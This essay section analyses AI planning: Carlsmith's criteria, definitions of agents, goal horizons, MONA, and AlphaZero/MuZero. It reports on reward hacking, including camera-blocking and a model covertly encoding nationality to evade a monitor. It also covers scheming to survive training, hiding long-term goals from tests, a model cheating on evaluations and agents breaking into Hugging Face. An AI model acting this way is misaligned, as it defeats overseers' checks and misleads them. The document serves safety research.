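| Stop inspecting the robots | $3 million | 5% |

The company opens a second depot, and the fourth program sends instructions to rent a building, hire staff and buy robots. If rents rise and the predicted earnings from the depot fall to $500,000, the company raises prices instead. The combined system responds to changes in what its actions would achieve, as a planner should.

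None of the programs needs to have the goal of making money for the company. The earnings program predicts earnings for any plan, including a terrible one, and the approval program has no goal that depends on which plan is chosen. The fourth program would divide up the plan to stop inspections in the same way as any other plan. The program that generates plans is the hardest to classify, because it searches for plans with high predicted earnings. But it need not predict what will happen when it hands the plan over, just as a language model can write a business plan without making that prediction.

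The company's objective lies in how it has connected the programs, including the 80% rule, so an engineer would not find it inside any one of them. Strategic awareness can arise in the same way. Suppose the earnings program has learned that companies make more money when they control their regulators. If the second program proposes a way to gain that control and the approval program fails to reject it, the company will carry it out. Knowledge about power therefore affects what this system does, whereas the robot's customer-service module had information about the control room but no influence on the robot's route.

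In Carlsmith's example, the designers intend the combination to plan. He also thinks planning could arise by accident when separate systems interact in complicated ways. Miehling and colleagues argue that developers focus too much on individual models' abilities and so underestimate what groups of models, people and tools can do. If they are right, testing each of the company's programs separately would miss the property that matters most for Carlsmith's argument.

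Building a planner from parts has a safety advantage, because people can do some of the work. For example, a real panel could judge each plan, replacing a program that predicts the panel's verdict. Carlsmith considers this a potentially useful check, but expects competition to put pressure on it as the other parts get faster. If the programs produce a hundred plans an hour and the panel takes a day to judge each one, the company will be tempted to consult the panel less often. Drexler is less convinced that such pressure will lead to full automation. The panel also has to be able to change the result, because if its members approve whatever they receive, it makes no difference whether people or a program do the job.

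A planner need not plan all the time either. Suppose the delivery robot saves computing power by taking the bridge automatically when the forecast is below 5%, and compares the two routes only on other mornings. An evaluator who watches it for a week of clear weather might conclude that it only follows a stored habit. Carlsmith counts it as a planner because it plans in some circumstances. To predict what it will do, the evaluator also needs to know when it plans.

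### Definitions that demand more

Many researchers and companies use "agent" for something narrower than Carlsmith's planner. Carlsmith explicitly counts MuZero, a game-playing program that plans with a learned model, as a planner, which makes it a useful test.

In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Ian Foster (2026) requires an agent to be persistent, autonomous and goal-directed, and to operate in an open environment. The agent must keep a memory that affects its later behaviour and decide for itself when to act. The environment is open if the agent isn't given a complete model of the task and must work out what its tools do and which observations matter. Foster ranks systems on a scale from fixed procedures to agents that generate open-ended courses of action, and places traditional planning programs one step short of agency.

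*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveys ways of measuring agents. It uses five dimensions instead of a single dividing line. These are interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and temporal coherence (consistent memory, context and intent over time).

| Definition | Would it include MuZero? | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Yes, because it uses a model to choose its moves | Identifying systems to which arguments about power might apply |
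| Miehling and colleagues | Probably, though with frozen weights it could not adapt to a change in the rules | Explaining what systems can do when they interact |
| Foster | Apparently not, because it plays when told to, in a closed game, and needs no memory of earlier games | Designing software that can control and supervise agents |
| Lassiter and Bent | To a degree, with more goal-directedness than autonomy | Comparing and testing agents |

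The verdicts on MuZero in the last three rows follow from applying each definition to how the program works. Foster excludes traditional planners because, he says, engineers give them a complete model. That reason doesn't quite fit MuZero, which learns its own model, but a board game is still very different from the open environments he has in mind.

Foster's requirements make sense for his purpose because the agents he has in mind raise two problems that MuZero doesn't raise when it plays chess. An agent that runs for weeks and pays for outside services can spend a lot of money before anyone notices, so its operators need budgets and ways to intervene. It might also mistake text on a malicious web page for instructions, so Foster asks which of its observations should be allowed to change its goals.

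Other definitions reflect concerns about supervision and governance. Miehling and colleagues say that several recent ones, including Chan and colleagues' (2023), mainly add that an agent can break a complex task into parts and carry them out with little human supervision. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel (2025) describe agents by their autonomy, effect on the world, goal complexity and generality, so that regulators can treat different kinds of agent differently. MuZero would rate low on generality because it can play only the games it has trained on.

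Companies that sell agents define them in ways that fit their products. Lassiter and Bent note that OpenAI emphasises completing tasks independently on a user's behalf, while Anthropic emphasises language models that direct their own work and use of tools. Anthropic's definition excludes MuZero only because it isn't a language model. Such differences can confuse customers. The survey cites a study in which some users hesitated to give an agent instructions because they didn't know how much it might do.

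A system that falls outside the narrower definitions may still matter for arguments about power. Foster excludes any language model that keeps no memory between uses. The office program that told the driver 60% doesn't need to remember anything from one morning to the next, so it could also fail his test. An engineer who allocates computing budgets can reasonably ignore the program, because it answers one question and stops. But it chose its answer to influence a person, and if its world model were broad enough, it could choose an answer because that answer would help it gain power.

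## Goals for one task and open-ended goals

The office program that gave the driver the 60% figure had a goal that lasted only as long as one answer. Carlsmith counts such systems as planners, even if they have no objectives between tasks and plan only one action, because his definition concerns how a system chooses. A planner that stops after an hour can choose the same way as one that never stops. But how long a system has a goal, and how far into the future that goal extends, strongly affect whether gaining power is worth the effort.

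### Episodic and continuing tasks

Reinforcement learning researchers distinguish episodic tasks from continuing ones. An episodic task is divided into bounded periods called *episodes*, such as one game of chess or one delivery, and the reward total resets after each. A continuing task, such as keeping a building at a comfortable temperature, has no natural end.

Training usually aims to raise the *return*, which is the total of present and future rewards. In a continuing task this total could grow without limit, so researchers give later rewards less weight. If r₀ is the reward now and rₖ is the reward k steps from now, the discounted return is

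G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …,

where the discount γ is a number from 0 up to 1. In an episodic task, the sum stops at the last step of the episode.

With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its weight, and a reward 1,000 steps away keeps about 0.004%. If the delivery robot makes one decision a minute, a reward 17 hours away has almost no effect on training. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts.

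The discount is a setting of the training procedure, so it doesn't necessarily describe the trained system. A network trained with γ = 0.99 might weigh the future differently, or it might not weigh outcomes at all, like the robot that stores "take A".

### Task length and horizon of concern

The length of task a system can complete is different from its *horizon of concern*, which is how far into the future its objective takes outcomes into account. Neither determines whether the system keeps its goal after the task ends. A goal is *open-ended* if the system keeps pursuing it across tasks and it has no built-in end point.

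How far ahead a robot's goal extends is separate from whether the goal is open-ended, meaning that it persists from one task to the next. Suppose a robot plants an acorn because it predicts that there will be an oak tree in 50 years. The task takes five minutes, but the robot's horizon of concern is 50 years. If it then starts its next job with a different goal that doesn't involve the acorn, its first goal was not open-ended. Another robot might choose whatever gives it the smoothest ride over the next minute, on every trip it makes. Its goal is open-ended, but its horizon of concern is only one minute.

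The best-known figures on AI systems' ability to do long tasks come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates these systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the *50% time horizon*, the time people typically need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. The figures measure only the length of tasks. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours, let alone that it has a goal concerning what happens two hours from now.

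To estimate a model's horizon, METR times human experts on a set of tasks, has the model attempt them, and fits a curve that one can write as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here, t is the time an expert takes, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 1, the model should succeed at 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) warned that better performance on long tasks can lower the estimated 80% horizon, even if the model does no worse on short tasks. This can happen because the curve has only two adjustable numbers, and better results on long tasks make it flatter.

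In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gave an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, but METR considered readings above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it then had. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements that November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Models did worse on work that needed judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful.

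The measurements have other weaknesses. METR (2026) found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat. The model tried to cheat more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. Equal ratios of task length also don't represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and concluded that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

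Success on test tasks may not carry over to ordinary work either. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such data that METR's chart badly overstates the length of real research task that AI can complete. OpenAI's figures look low beside a 16-hour horizon, but the two organisations used different tasks and criteria for success. Settling that dispute would not reveal any model's horizon of concern, because a model can complete a week's work without caring about anything after the deadline.

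### How the time left changes a plan

Suppose a planner can give up 1 point now to acquire a resource that returns 0.1 points at each later step. The resource returns 0.5 points over five steps, a net loss of 0.5, and 5 points over 50 steps, a net gain of 4. The planner should acquire it only if more than ten steps remain.

A discount has a similar effect even when the task never ends. With γ = 0.9, returns of 0.1 at every later step are worth 0.9 points in total, so they never make up for the points given up to get the resource. With γ = 0.99, the same returns are worth 9.9 points.

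A resource's value to a planner depends on how far ahead the planner's goals extend. If a planner has five steps left in its present task but its goals also cover the next ten tasks, the resource may be well worth having. Getting the resource also takes time. If this takes 45 of the planner's 50 steps, only five remain in which to use it.

Carlsmith's *adequate time horizon* condition (2025) covers both the time a system needs to gain power and the time it needs to use it. The necessary horizon depends on how quickly the system can do both, so no fixed number of hours or days separates safe planners from dangerous ones.

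In his 2021 report, Carlsmith considered whether designers could make planners safer by giving them short-term, or *myopic*, objectives. A planner with a long horizon has more reason to make temporary sacrifices, such as behaving well until people deploy it. It is also more likely to try to keep power, which a myopic planner may give up after using it. He thought myopia might well help, but noted that a very capable system could do a lot of harm in a short time. A system might also interfere with the clock that defines its deadline.

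A planner whose goal concerns only one task can still take actions outside that task. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR reported in August that their main apparent motive was to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

Carlsmith saw two obstacles to relying on myopia. First, people will want systems to pursue long-term aims, such as running a factory or managing a series of scientific experiments. Myopic systems could do parts of this work, with people deciding how the parts fit together, but competition would push companies to automate those decisions too. Second, designers may not be able to make a trained system myopic, especially if they train it on tasks with many steps. He added that a short horizon is a fairly coarse property, so it may be easier to produce and check for than most properties of an objective.

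In 2025, Carlsmith saw no strong argument that systems with unlimited horizons would be commercially useful, and he thought many of the tasks people want done are too short to make large-scale power-seeking worthwhile. But helping a company grow over five years or managing someone's retirement savings probably requires a fairly long horizon. A long horizon could also arise by accident. A system trained to be harmless, for example, might develop the goal of minimising harm in the distant future.

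### Two meanings of "episode"

Whether training produces longer-term goals than designers intend depends partly on how far into the future an action's consequences still affect training. *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith's report on whether AI systems might behave well in training to gain power later, distinguishes two meanings of "episode" that people often conflate.

The *intuitive episode* is a natural-looking unit that designers have chosen to call an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The *incentivized episode* is the span of time over which training directly pressures a model to care about the results of its actions. Most networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would improve the score. If an action's consequences can affect those adjustments only within the next ten minutes, the incentivized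 episode lasts ten minutes. The incentivized episode can't be longer than the training run. Carlsmith's *Two concepts of an "episode"* gives the example of a run from January 1 to July 1, in which no consequence more than six months away could have influenced the model.

A goal for one task and an open-ended goal can favor different actions. In one of Carlsmith's examples, designers call each day an episode, and each day an agent either takes 1 point for itself or gives 10 points to the next day's agent. Always giving earns 10 points a day in the long run, while always taking earns 1. Within any single day, though, taking earns one point more than giving, whatever happened the day before.

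Krueger and colleagues ran this kind of test with simple agents in 2020. Agents trained by a basic policy-gradient method, which makes actions that earned more reward more likely, learned to take the point. For them, the incentivized episode was a day. Some agents trained by Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings, instead learned to give almost 90% of the time. This was surprising because the algorithm ignored rewards from later days. However, an agent that usually gives also tends to start each day with 10 points from the day before. Its estimate of the value of giving includes those points, so it overestimates how much giving earns within the day.

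Other layers of selection can have the same effect. Suppose designers train 1,000 agents on 100 games each and keep the one that does best in the last game. An agent that could sacrifice earlier games to improve its final result would have an advantage, even if the designers called each game an episode. Similarly, Carlsmith notes that although language models learn to predict one *token* (a piece of text) at a time, training also rewards them for computation that helps with later tokens.

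Carlsmith recommends examining the details of a training process and running experiments before assuming that it doesn't reward planning beyond an episode. He acknowledges that the incentivized episode is hard to define. For example, an overseer might reward a model today for actions that she predicts will raise a company's profit in five years. If she predicts well, the model may do best by actually aiming at long-term profit. Carlsmith still counts this goal as reaching beyond the episode, because the profit comes too late to affect the training. One commenter on the essay considered the concept confused and objected to ruling something out by definition when it may only be rare.

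### How a goal could reach beyond the episode

Training can produce a goal that extends beyond the period the designers had in mind. If they reward a model for collecting gold coins within ten minutes, it might learn the goal of collecting as many coins as possible over all time. This goal earns the same reward as the intended one as long as the model never has to choose between coins now and coins later.

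In *Two sources of beyond-episode goals*, Carlsmith considers this the most common account of how scheming might start. The model first develops the long-term goal for reasons unrelated to scheming. Later it learns that it is in training and that training could change its goals, so it starts to perform well in order to keep its goal and collect more coins once training is over.

One argument for expecting open-ended goals is that goals don't normally come with time limits. A model that has five minutes to solve a mathematics problem might still care whether someone solves it next week, and making it indifferent may take extra work. Models may also measure time in their own units. A personal assistant might learn to finish a job within 100 clicks, but that could take a month if its user goes away between clicks. A longer-term goal might also emerge when a model with many vague impulses reflects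 on what it wants, as a few people come to care about the far future through philosophy.

However, training never directly rewards concern for what happens after the episode, and it penalises the model whenever such concern reduces its reward. Carlsmith imagines the mathematics model using its five minutes to write a passionate letter urging the world to solve the problem within a century. This might make the problem more likely to be solved eventually, but the model would score badly. Even without such a dramatic mistake, working towards the distant future takes effort that the model could have used to get more reward.

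Designers can also search for long-term goals and train against them. They could offer the coin-collecting model a chance to give up coins now for more coins later, and penalise it for accepting. This works best before the model understands that it is in training. Once it does, a model whose goal is to collect coins over all time might hide that goal by turning down the offer.

A goal can stay within the episode without mentioning time. A model whose only goal is to give an honest answer, whatever follows from it, has no reason to influence what happens next week. Carlsmith is also sceptical of the comparison with philosophical reflection. Plenty of people reflect on their lives and still choose short-term goals, and he worries that AI safety researchers who care about the far future may too readily expect machines to care about it too.

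Training might also lengthen a model's goal less directly, because a longer goal would give it a reason to perform well. Suppose a model that understands its situation is supposed to help with science, but has learned to satisfy its own curiosity during each episode, which earns less than the maximum reward. If its curiosity extended over years, it might decide to be as helpful as possible now in order to survive training and investigate the universe later. The longer goal would then earn more reward than the shorter one.

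This is difficult because gradient descent works by small changes, each of which normally has to improve the score. Making the model curious about the next 11 minutes instead of ten wouldn't give it a reason to scheme. Carlsmith compares this to someone who mainly wants to spend time with his family this week. No tiny adjustment to his brain seems likely to make him devote himself to the distant future. However, Carlsmith doesn't rule this route out. People once found it just as hard to see how eyes could evolve, and a large network can change in so many ways at once that intuitions about what small steps can achieve are unreliable.

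The objection is weaker if a model already has some long-term curiosity, since training could gradually strengthen it. For the coin-collecting model, the most useful evidence would come from offering it many different trades between present and future coins while it still doesn't know it is in training. The arguments alone don't establish how often training produces a long-term goal, or how reliably such tests would remove it.

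### Training with a horizon of one step

Designers can at least shorten the span over which training rewards planning. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes this to prevent some kinds of *reward hacking*, in which a system gets a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. It targets hacks that take several steps, such as disabling a sensor and later exploiting its absence.

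Ordinary reinforcement learning judges an action by its own reward plus the discounted rewards that come after it. Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA, trains the system to choose the action a that maximises

r(a) + A(a),

where r(a) is the immediate reward and A(a) is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer, who can be a person or another program, may look as far ahead as she likes. But her estimate must not depend on what actually happens after the action. The system can therefore learn long plans that look good to the overseer, while training gives it no credit for a surprising plan that only turns out to earn a lot. This lets a system complete long tasks without training it to care about anything beyond its next step.

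Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three experiments, including one on a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. They wanted the agent to push one box into the hole, where the camera would detect it and end the episode. The agent gained 1 point for each box in the hole and lost 0.01 for each step. If it blocked the camera with one box, it could get both into the hole, and the extra point would offset the penalty for up to 100 extra steps. Agents trained with a long enough horizon learned to block the camera. An agent trained with a one-step horizon and approval based on the intended behaviour pushed in only one box. When the researchers added errors to the approval, the agent sometimes needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but they could still find a horizon at which it didn't block the camera.

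The other two experiments used Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash and had two steps per episode. In one, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, even if they covered very little of the problem. Ordinary training taught the model to write easy tests and then programs that passed them without solving the problem. Training with MONA led to lower measured reward but better programs, as judged by separate, more thorough tests. To leave room for improvement, the researchers first told the model that it was a bad programmer, which they acknowledge may have affected how it learned.

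In the other experiment, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application using only the rewritten version. The researchers set up the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten version. The model trained in the ordinary way hardly ever triggered the monitor, yet scored higher than should have been possible without knowing the nationality. It had learned to convey nationality through its tone. When the researchers changed a Welsh applicant to an English one and left everything else the same, the model described the same finances more negatively.

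Changing the nationalities sharply reduced the ordinary model's score, which confirmed that its decisions depended on them. It had no effect on the MONA model, which scored about as well as possible without using nationality. Both methods used the same rewards in these experiments and differed only in whether the reward for the second step could influence what the model learned to do in the first.

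The rule about the overseer's estimate mattered. Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing approval on the loan decision that a fixed copy of the model made after reading the rewritten application. The model again learned to convey nationality through its tone, because this improved the copy's decisions and so increased the approval the model received.

MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take only one step. In the programming experiment, for example, the model could write a program that listed the answers to the tests. MONA also leaves a system with an incentive to mislead the overseer about its present action. The system learns only strategies that the overseer can recognise as good, so Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could have produced the AlphaGo move that first looked like a mistake to expert players and later proved brilliant. They don't recommend the method for today's systems,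 but think it may be useful for much more capable ones whose plans people can't evaluate.

In Carlsmith's terms, MONA is meant to reduce the incentivized episode to a single step, but the trained model's goals could still extend beyond that step. Farquhar and colleagues do not guarantee otherwise. A language model may have acquired long-term aims before MONA training began, for instance from a character its developers gave it, and it could pursue a hack over several steps even though MONA never rewarded that.

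## AlphaZero and MuZero

AlphaZero and MuZero are good test cases for the criteria. A chess program's task ends with the game, and its designers may know exactly how it plans because they wrote the planner, whereas it can be hard to tell what a language model's goals are or how far they extend. Carlsmith counts AlphaZero, MuZero and their predecessor AlphaGo as agentic planners.

The AI company DeepMind developed AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero. In March 2016, a version of AlphaGo that had first learned to predict the moves of human experts beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international Go titles, by four games to one. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing against itself and beat the earlier version by 100 games to none. AlphaZero extended the method to chess and to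 shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. MuZero, from 2019, also learned for itself what its moves would lead to.

### One move of AlphaZero

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes AlphaZero, which combines the rules of the game, a neural network and a search procedure.

AlphaZero uses the rules of the game as its world model. Given a position and a legal move, a simulator supplied by the designers computes the next position and detects whether the game is over and who has won. This model is perfectly accurate, but it doesn't indicate which moves are good.

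For any position, the network gives the search a probability for each move, which guides it towards promising moves, and a single *value* between −1 and +1. The value estimates the result for the player whose turn it is, counting a loss as −1, a draw as 0 and a win as +1. If that player would win 50% of the time, draw 30% and lose 20%, the correct value is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3.

The search procedure, *Monte Carlo tree search*, decides which lines of play to examine. It builds a tree with the current position at the root and a branch for each possible move. During training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations before every move, each of which went as follows:

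1. Starting at the root, the program follows the tree from move to move until it reaches a position that it has not yet evaluated.
2. The network estimates the value of that position and gives probabilities for the moves that could follow.
3. The program goes back along the path and includes the new value in the average for every move on it. What is good for one player is bad for the other, so the sign changes at each turn.

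In match play, AlphaZero then plays the move it examined most often. This is safer than choosing the move with the highest average, which might be based on only one or two simulations.

At each position in the first step, the program takes the move with the highest score, where

score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n).

Q is the average value of the positions the program has reached through this move, P is the probability the network gives the move, n is the number of simulations that have taken it, and N is the total number for all the moves available in the position. The constant c sets how strongly the program favours moves it has rarely examined.

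Suppose that c is 1.5 and the program has run 16 simulations from a position with three moves.

| Move | Q | P | n | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 9 | 0.5 + 0.12 = 0.62 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.4 + 0.60 = 1.00 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.3 + 0.45 = 0.75 |

Move A has the best average, but the program has already examined it nine times, so it examines B next. Suppose this simulation finds a strong reply by the opponent, and the new position has a value of −0.6. B's average falls from 0.4 to 0.2. The scores are now 0.62 for A, 0.72 for B and 0.76 for C, so the program examines C next. With more simulations, the second part of the formula shrinks for moves the program examines often, and its choice of move depends increasingly on the averages.

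AlphaZero uses the same rule to choose the opponent's replies, but with positions valued from the opponent's side. It therefore plans against a simulated opponent that plays the way it does.

With this method, AlphaZero searched about 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish, a conventional chess program that won the 2016 computer chess championship, searched 70 million. AlphaZero won 28 games of their 100-game match and drew the rest.

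### How the search teaches the network

AlphaZero's network starts with random weights and learns from games the program plays against itself. Training moves its value estimates towards the final results of those games, and its move probabilities towards the share of simulations the search spent on each move. For example, if the search spent 600 of its 800 simulations on move B, training would move the network's probability for B towards 75%. As the network improves, the search finds better moves, which the network is then trained to predict.

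The network thus learns to reproduce the results of earlier planning without repeating it, much as a driver who once worked out the best route to the office now takes it without thinking. In principle, most of the program's strength could come from this learned behavior, with the search adding little.

Silver and colleagues measured how much search adds in Go by comparing the full AlphaGo Zero program, given five seconds a move, with its network alone, which played the move it gave the highest probability. On the Elo scale they used, a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. The network alone reached 3,055 points, close to the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015. With search, the program reached 5,185. Taken literally, the gap of 2,130 points means that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. That figure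 is too extreme to check, but search clearly accounted for a large part of the program's strength.

The result also shows how much a network can do without the planner. A commenter on *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*, a forum post that compares planning programs with goal-directed animals, argues that AlphaZero still seems fairly goal-directed without its tree search.

### What MuZero changes

AlphaZero's search uses the rules of the game to work out the next position, list the legal moves and recognise the end of the game, so it can't be applied to a task whose rules nobody can write down. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) replaced the simulator inside the search with a learned model. The resulting system, MuZero, still receives a list of legal moves for the actual position, but not for the simulated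 positions in its search.

The model consists of three functions, all of them neural networks:

- h takes the recent observations, such as the board or the video-game screen, and returns a *hidden state* s⁰, which is a block of numbers.
- g takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state.
- f takes a hidden state and returns move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does for a board position.

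To choose a move, MuZero encodes the current situation once with h. It then builds a search tree much like AlphaZero's, using g to step from one hidden state to the next and f to evaluate each new one. The search can try illegal moves or continue past the end of the game, but this does little harm because illegal moves never occur in the recorded games and the network soon learns to give them very little probability.

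Training takes a moment t from a recorded game and feeds the model the next five actions that the program actually took. It then compares the model's predictions with what happened. The quantity that training reduces is

l = Σ [ lʳ(u, r) + lᵛ(z, v) + lᵖ(π, p) ] + c‖θ‖²,

where the sum runs over the starting moment and the five steps after it. The first term is the error in the predicted reward r, compared with the actual reward u. The second is the error in the predicted value v. In board games its target, z, is the final result of the game, and in Atari video games it is the reward over the next ten steps plus the search's estimate of what follows. The third term measures how far the move probabilities p differ from π, the shares of simulations that the search gave to each move. The last term keeps the weights θ from growing too large, and c here is simply a constant that sets its strength.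 In board games, where the only reward is the result, the designers leave out the first term.

This formula doesn't compare the hidden state with the board, so the hidden state doesn't have to encode where the pieces are or allow anyone to reconstruct the board. For Atari games, h condenses about 1.2 million input numbers into 9,216, and training doesn't require it to keep details that don't affect the score.

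The underlying idea is *value equivalence*. A model is value equivalent to the real environment if, from the same starting point, a course of action earns the same total reward in the model as in reality. Suppose the delivery robot can take either of two streets from the bridge to a customer, and each takes four minutes. A value-equivalent model could represent both streets by a single state that means "four minutes to go". The robot would deliver as quickly as it would with a full street map. But if residents of one street complained about the noise and the depot asked the robot to avoid that street, the model wouldn't help, because it doesn't distinguish the two streets.

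This weakens the usual advantage of a separate world model, that a system can keep it when the objective changes. If engineers changed AlphaZero's objective to finishing each game with as many pawns as possible, its network would need retraining, but its simulator would still track every pawn correctly. MuZero's hidden states might omit pawns that didn't affect who won, so its model might need retraining too.

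### How much MuZero's planning contributes

In Go, MuZero played slightly better than AlphaZero, although its search wasn't given the rules. When Schrittwieser and colleagues let both programs search for up to ten seconds a move, about 100 times as long as in training, MuZero improved as much as AlphaZero, which had a perfect simulator. This is strong evidence that MuZero's model represents the consequences of moves well enough to compare them in long searches, even though it was trained to predict only five steps ahead.

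In Atari, MuZero set a new record for average performance over 57 games and did better than the previous leading program, which had no model, in 42 of them. But unlike in Go, longer searches helped only slightly, and the benefit stopped at about 100 simulations. MuZero still played well with a single simulation, which amounts to using the network's initial output without searching further. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that by the end of training the network had learned to choose good actions without needing search, and that the model was probably less accurate in Atari than in Go.

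Planning still mattered during training. In the game Ms. Pac-Man, the researchers replaced MuZero's training method with a standard one that uses no search, keeping the network size and the amount of training the same. This version learned more slowly than MuZero and ended with a much lower score.

In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick and colleagues (2020) removed or changed parts of MuZero to study how planning contributes to its performance. In most of the environments they tested, search helped mainly during training, by giving the network better moves to imitate and more informative experience to learn from. Simple, shallow planning often worked as well as more complex planning. Search after training helped only slightly in situations the program had not trained on, and only when the model was very accurate. They concluded that many popular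 test environments may not require sophisticated reasoning. The results therefore partly reflect the choice of environments, and they are compatible with the large benefit of search in Go.

MuZero also failed completely at some games, including Montezuma's Revenge, where it scored 0 and human testers averaged 4,753. The player in that game has to complete a long series of steps before earning any points. Value equivalence may partly explain why this is hard for MuZero. If a program never earns a reward during training, a model that predicts zero for every course of action makes no error in its rewards or values, so it learns nothing about ladders and keys from those two terms. A model trained to predict the screen could learn about them before the program scores its first point.

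*What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) examines a less obvious weakness, which is that MuZero's model may be inaccurate for policies that differ from the program's own. Training corrects the model only along the sequences of actions that the program played, so its predictions for other sequences may be wrong without adding to the loss. If the delivery robot had always driven over the bridge by day, a model trained this way might predict daytime trips perfectly and night trips badly. Yet a planner needs good predictions about unfamiliar courses of action to discover that one of them is better. AlphaZero has this problem only in its value estimates, because its simulator applies the rules correctly even in unfamiliar positions.

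MuZero's original model predicts a single next state for each action, which doesn't suit games of chance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists later extensions of the design for environments that involve chance, for larger sets of possible actions and for learning from less experience.

*Thinker* (Chung, Anokhin and Krueger, 2023) calls the tree search in AlphaZero and MuZero handcrafted, because people chose the rule for what to examine. *Thinker* instead gives an agent a learned model and typically 19 imaginary steps before each real one, and lets training determine how the agent uses them. The agent can try several plans or ignore the model. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, it solved 94.5% of levels, while the same learning method without the model solved 56.7% after equal experience. A planner of this kind is partly built in and partly learned, and its use of the model can vary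 by situation.

### Applying the criteria

| Criterion | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| World model | The rules of one game, supplied by the designers | A learned network that predicts rewards, values and moves |
| Objective | The best expected result in the present game | The same in board games, and a high discounted score in Atari |
| Choice by predicted outcomes | Yes | Yes, though in many Atari games the search rarely improves much on habit |
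| Duration of the goal | Until the game ends | Until the game ends |
| Strategic awareness | None | None |

AlphaZero and MuZero choose one move at a time and search again after each reply, rather than fixing a whole plan in advance. This still counts as making and executing a plan in Carlsmith's sense, just as it would for a driver who checks the map at each junction. Because the objective stays the same from move to move, each program usually continues with the plan it began unless the opponent's reply makes another one better.

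AlphaZero chooses moves by their outcomes, but it relies partly on stored judgement, because its network's value estimates replace searching to the end of the game. Psychologists test rats by making a familiar reward less attractive, and a similar test shows where this matters. Suppose AlphaZero needs to win its last game of a tournament, so an engineer changes the simulator to score a draw as −1. Near the end of the game, where simulations reach final positions, AlphaZero will start avoiding draws at once. In the opening, it will still rely on a network that values a draw at 0, and may steer towards a drawish position as before. It would need retraining to avoid draws throughout the game. MuZero would not respond to the new scoring at all before retraining, because its search uses the network's values even for finished games.

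Even in the opening, AlphaZero compares the positions its moves lead to, and it rejects a natural-looking move if the search finds a refutation. It is therefore planning there too, though a strict critic might conclude that it plans only near the end of the game and acts from habit at the beginning. The outdated values are a fault in how it rates the outcomes, the same kind of mistake people make when they keep working for a prize they no longer want.

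The planner's influence on behaviour is harder to judge in MuZero's Atari games. MuZero always selects its action through search, but if the network would have chosen the same action without it, planning made no difference on that occasion. To predict what MuZero will do in an Atari game, an evaluator may only need to know what the network would choose without search, whereas in Go the network alone would be a much weaker player.

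AlphaZero and MuZero have objectives with unusually clear time horizons. In board games, neither program discounts the future, so a win on move 200 counts as much as a win on move 30. The result of the next game counts for nothing, because the values that the search compares don't include it. In Atari games, MuZero multiplies rewards by 0.997 for each step of delay, which halves the weight of a point after about 231 steps. This discount still applies after training, because the search uses it whenever the program chooses an action.

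Like AlphaGo, both programs lack strategic awareness because of limits in their models, not in their search. Suppose a programmer added a move called "unplug the opponent" to the simulator and scored it as a win. Once a simulation tried the move, the search would find a value of +1, and the program would soon choose it over any ordinary move. It would treat the move the same way it treats checkmate, without understanding electricity or opponents.

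### Is a game a world?

One might object that AlphaZero's model is too narrow to be a model of the world, because a person who understands the world understands more than one board game. AlphaZero's simulator covers only an artificial board. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess can't play Go well.

Breadth of knowledge is a poor test of whether a system plans, although the objection is right that these programs know very little. A grandmaster working out a combination of moves is clearly planning, even though she may be thinking only about the pieces. Her other knowledge plays no part in the choice of move, because a complete model of the board is enough for that, so planning doesn't require a broad model.

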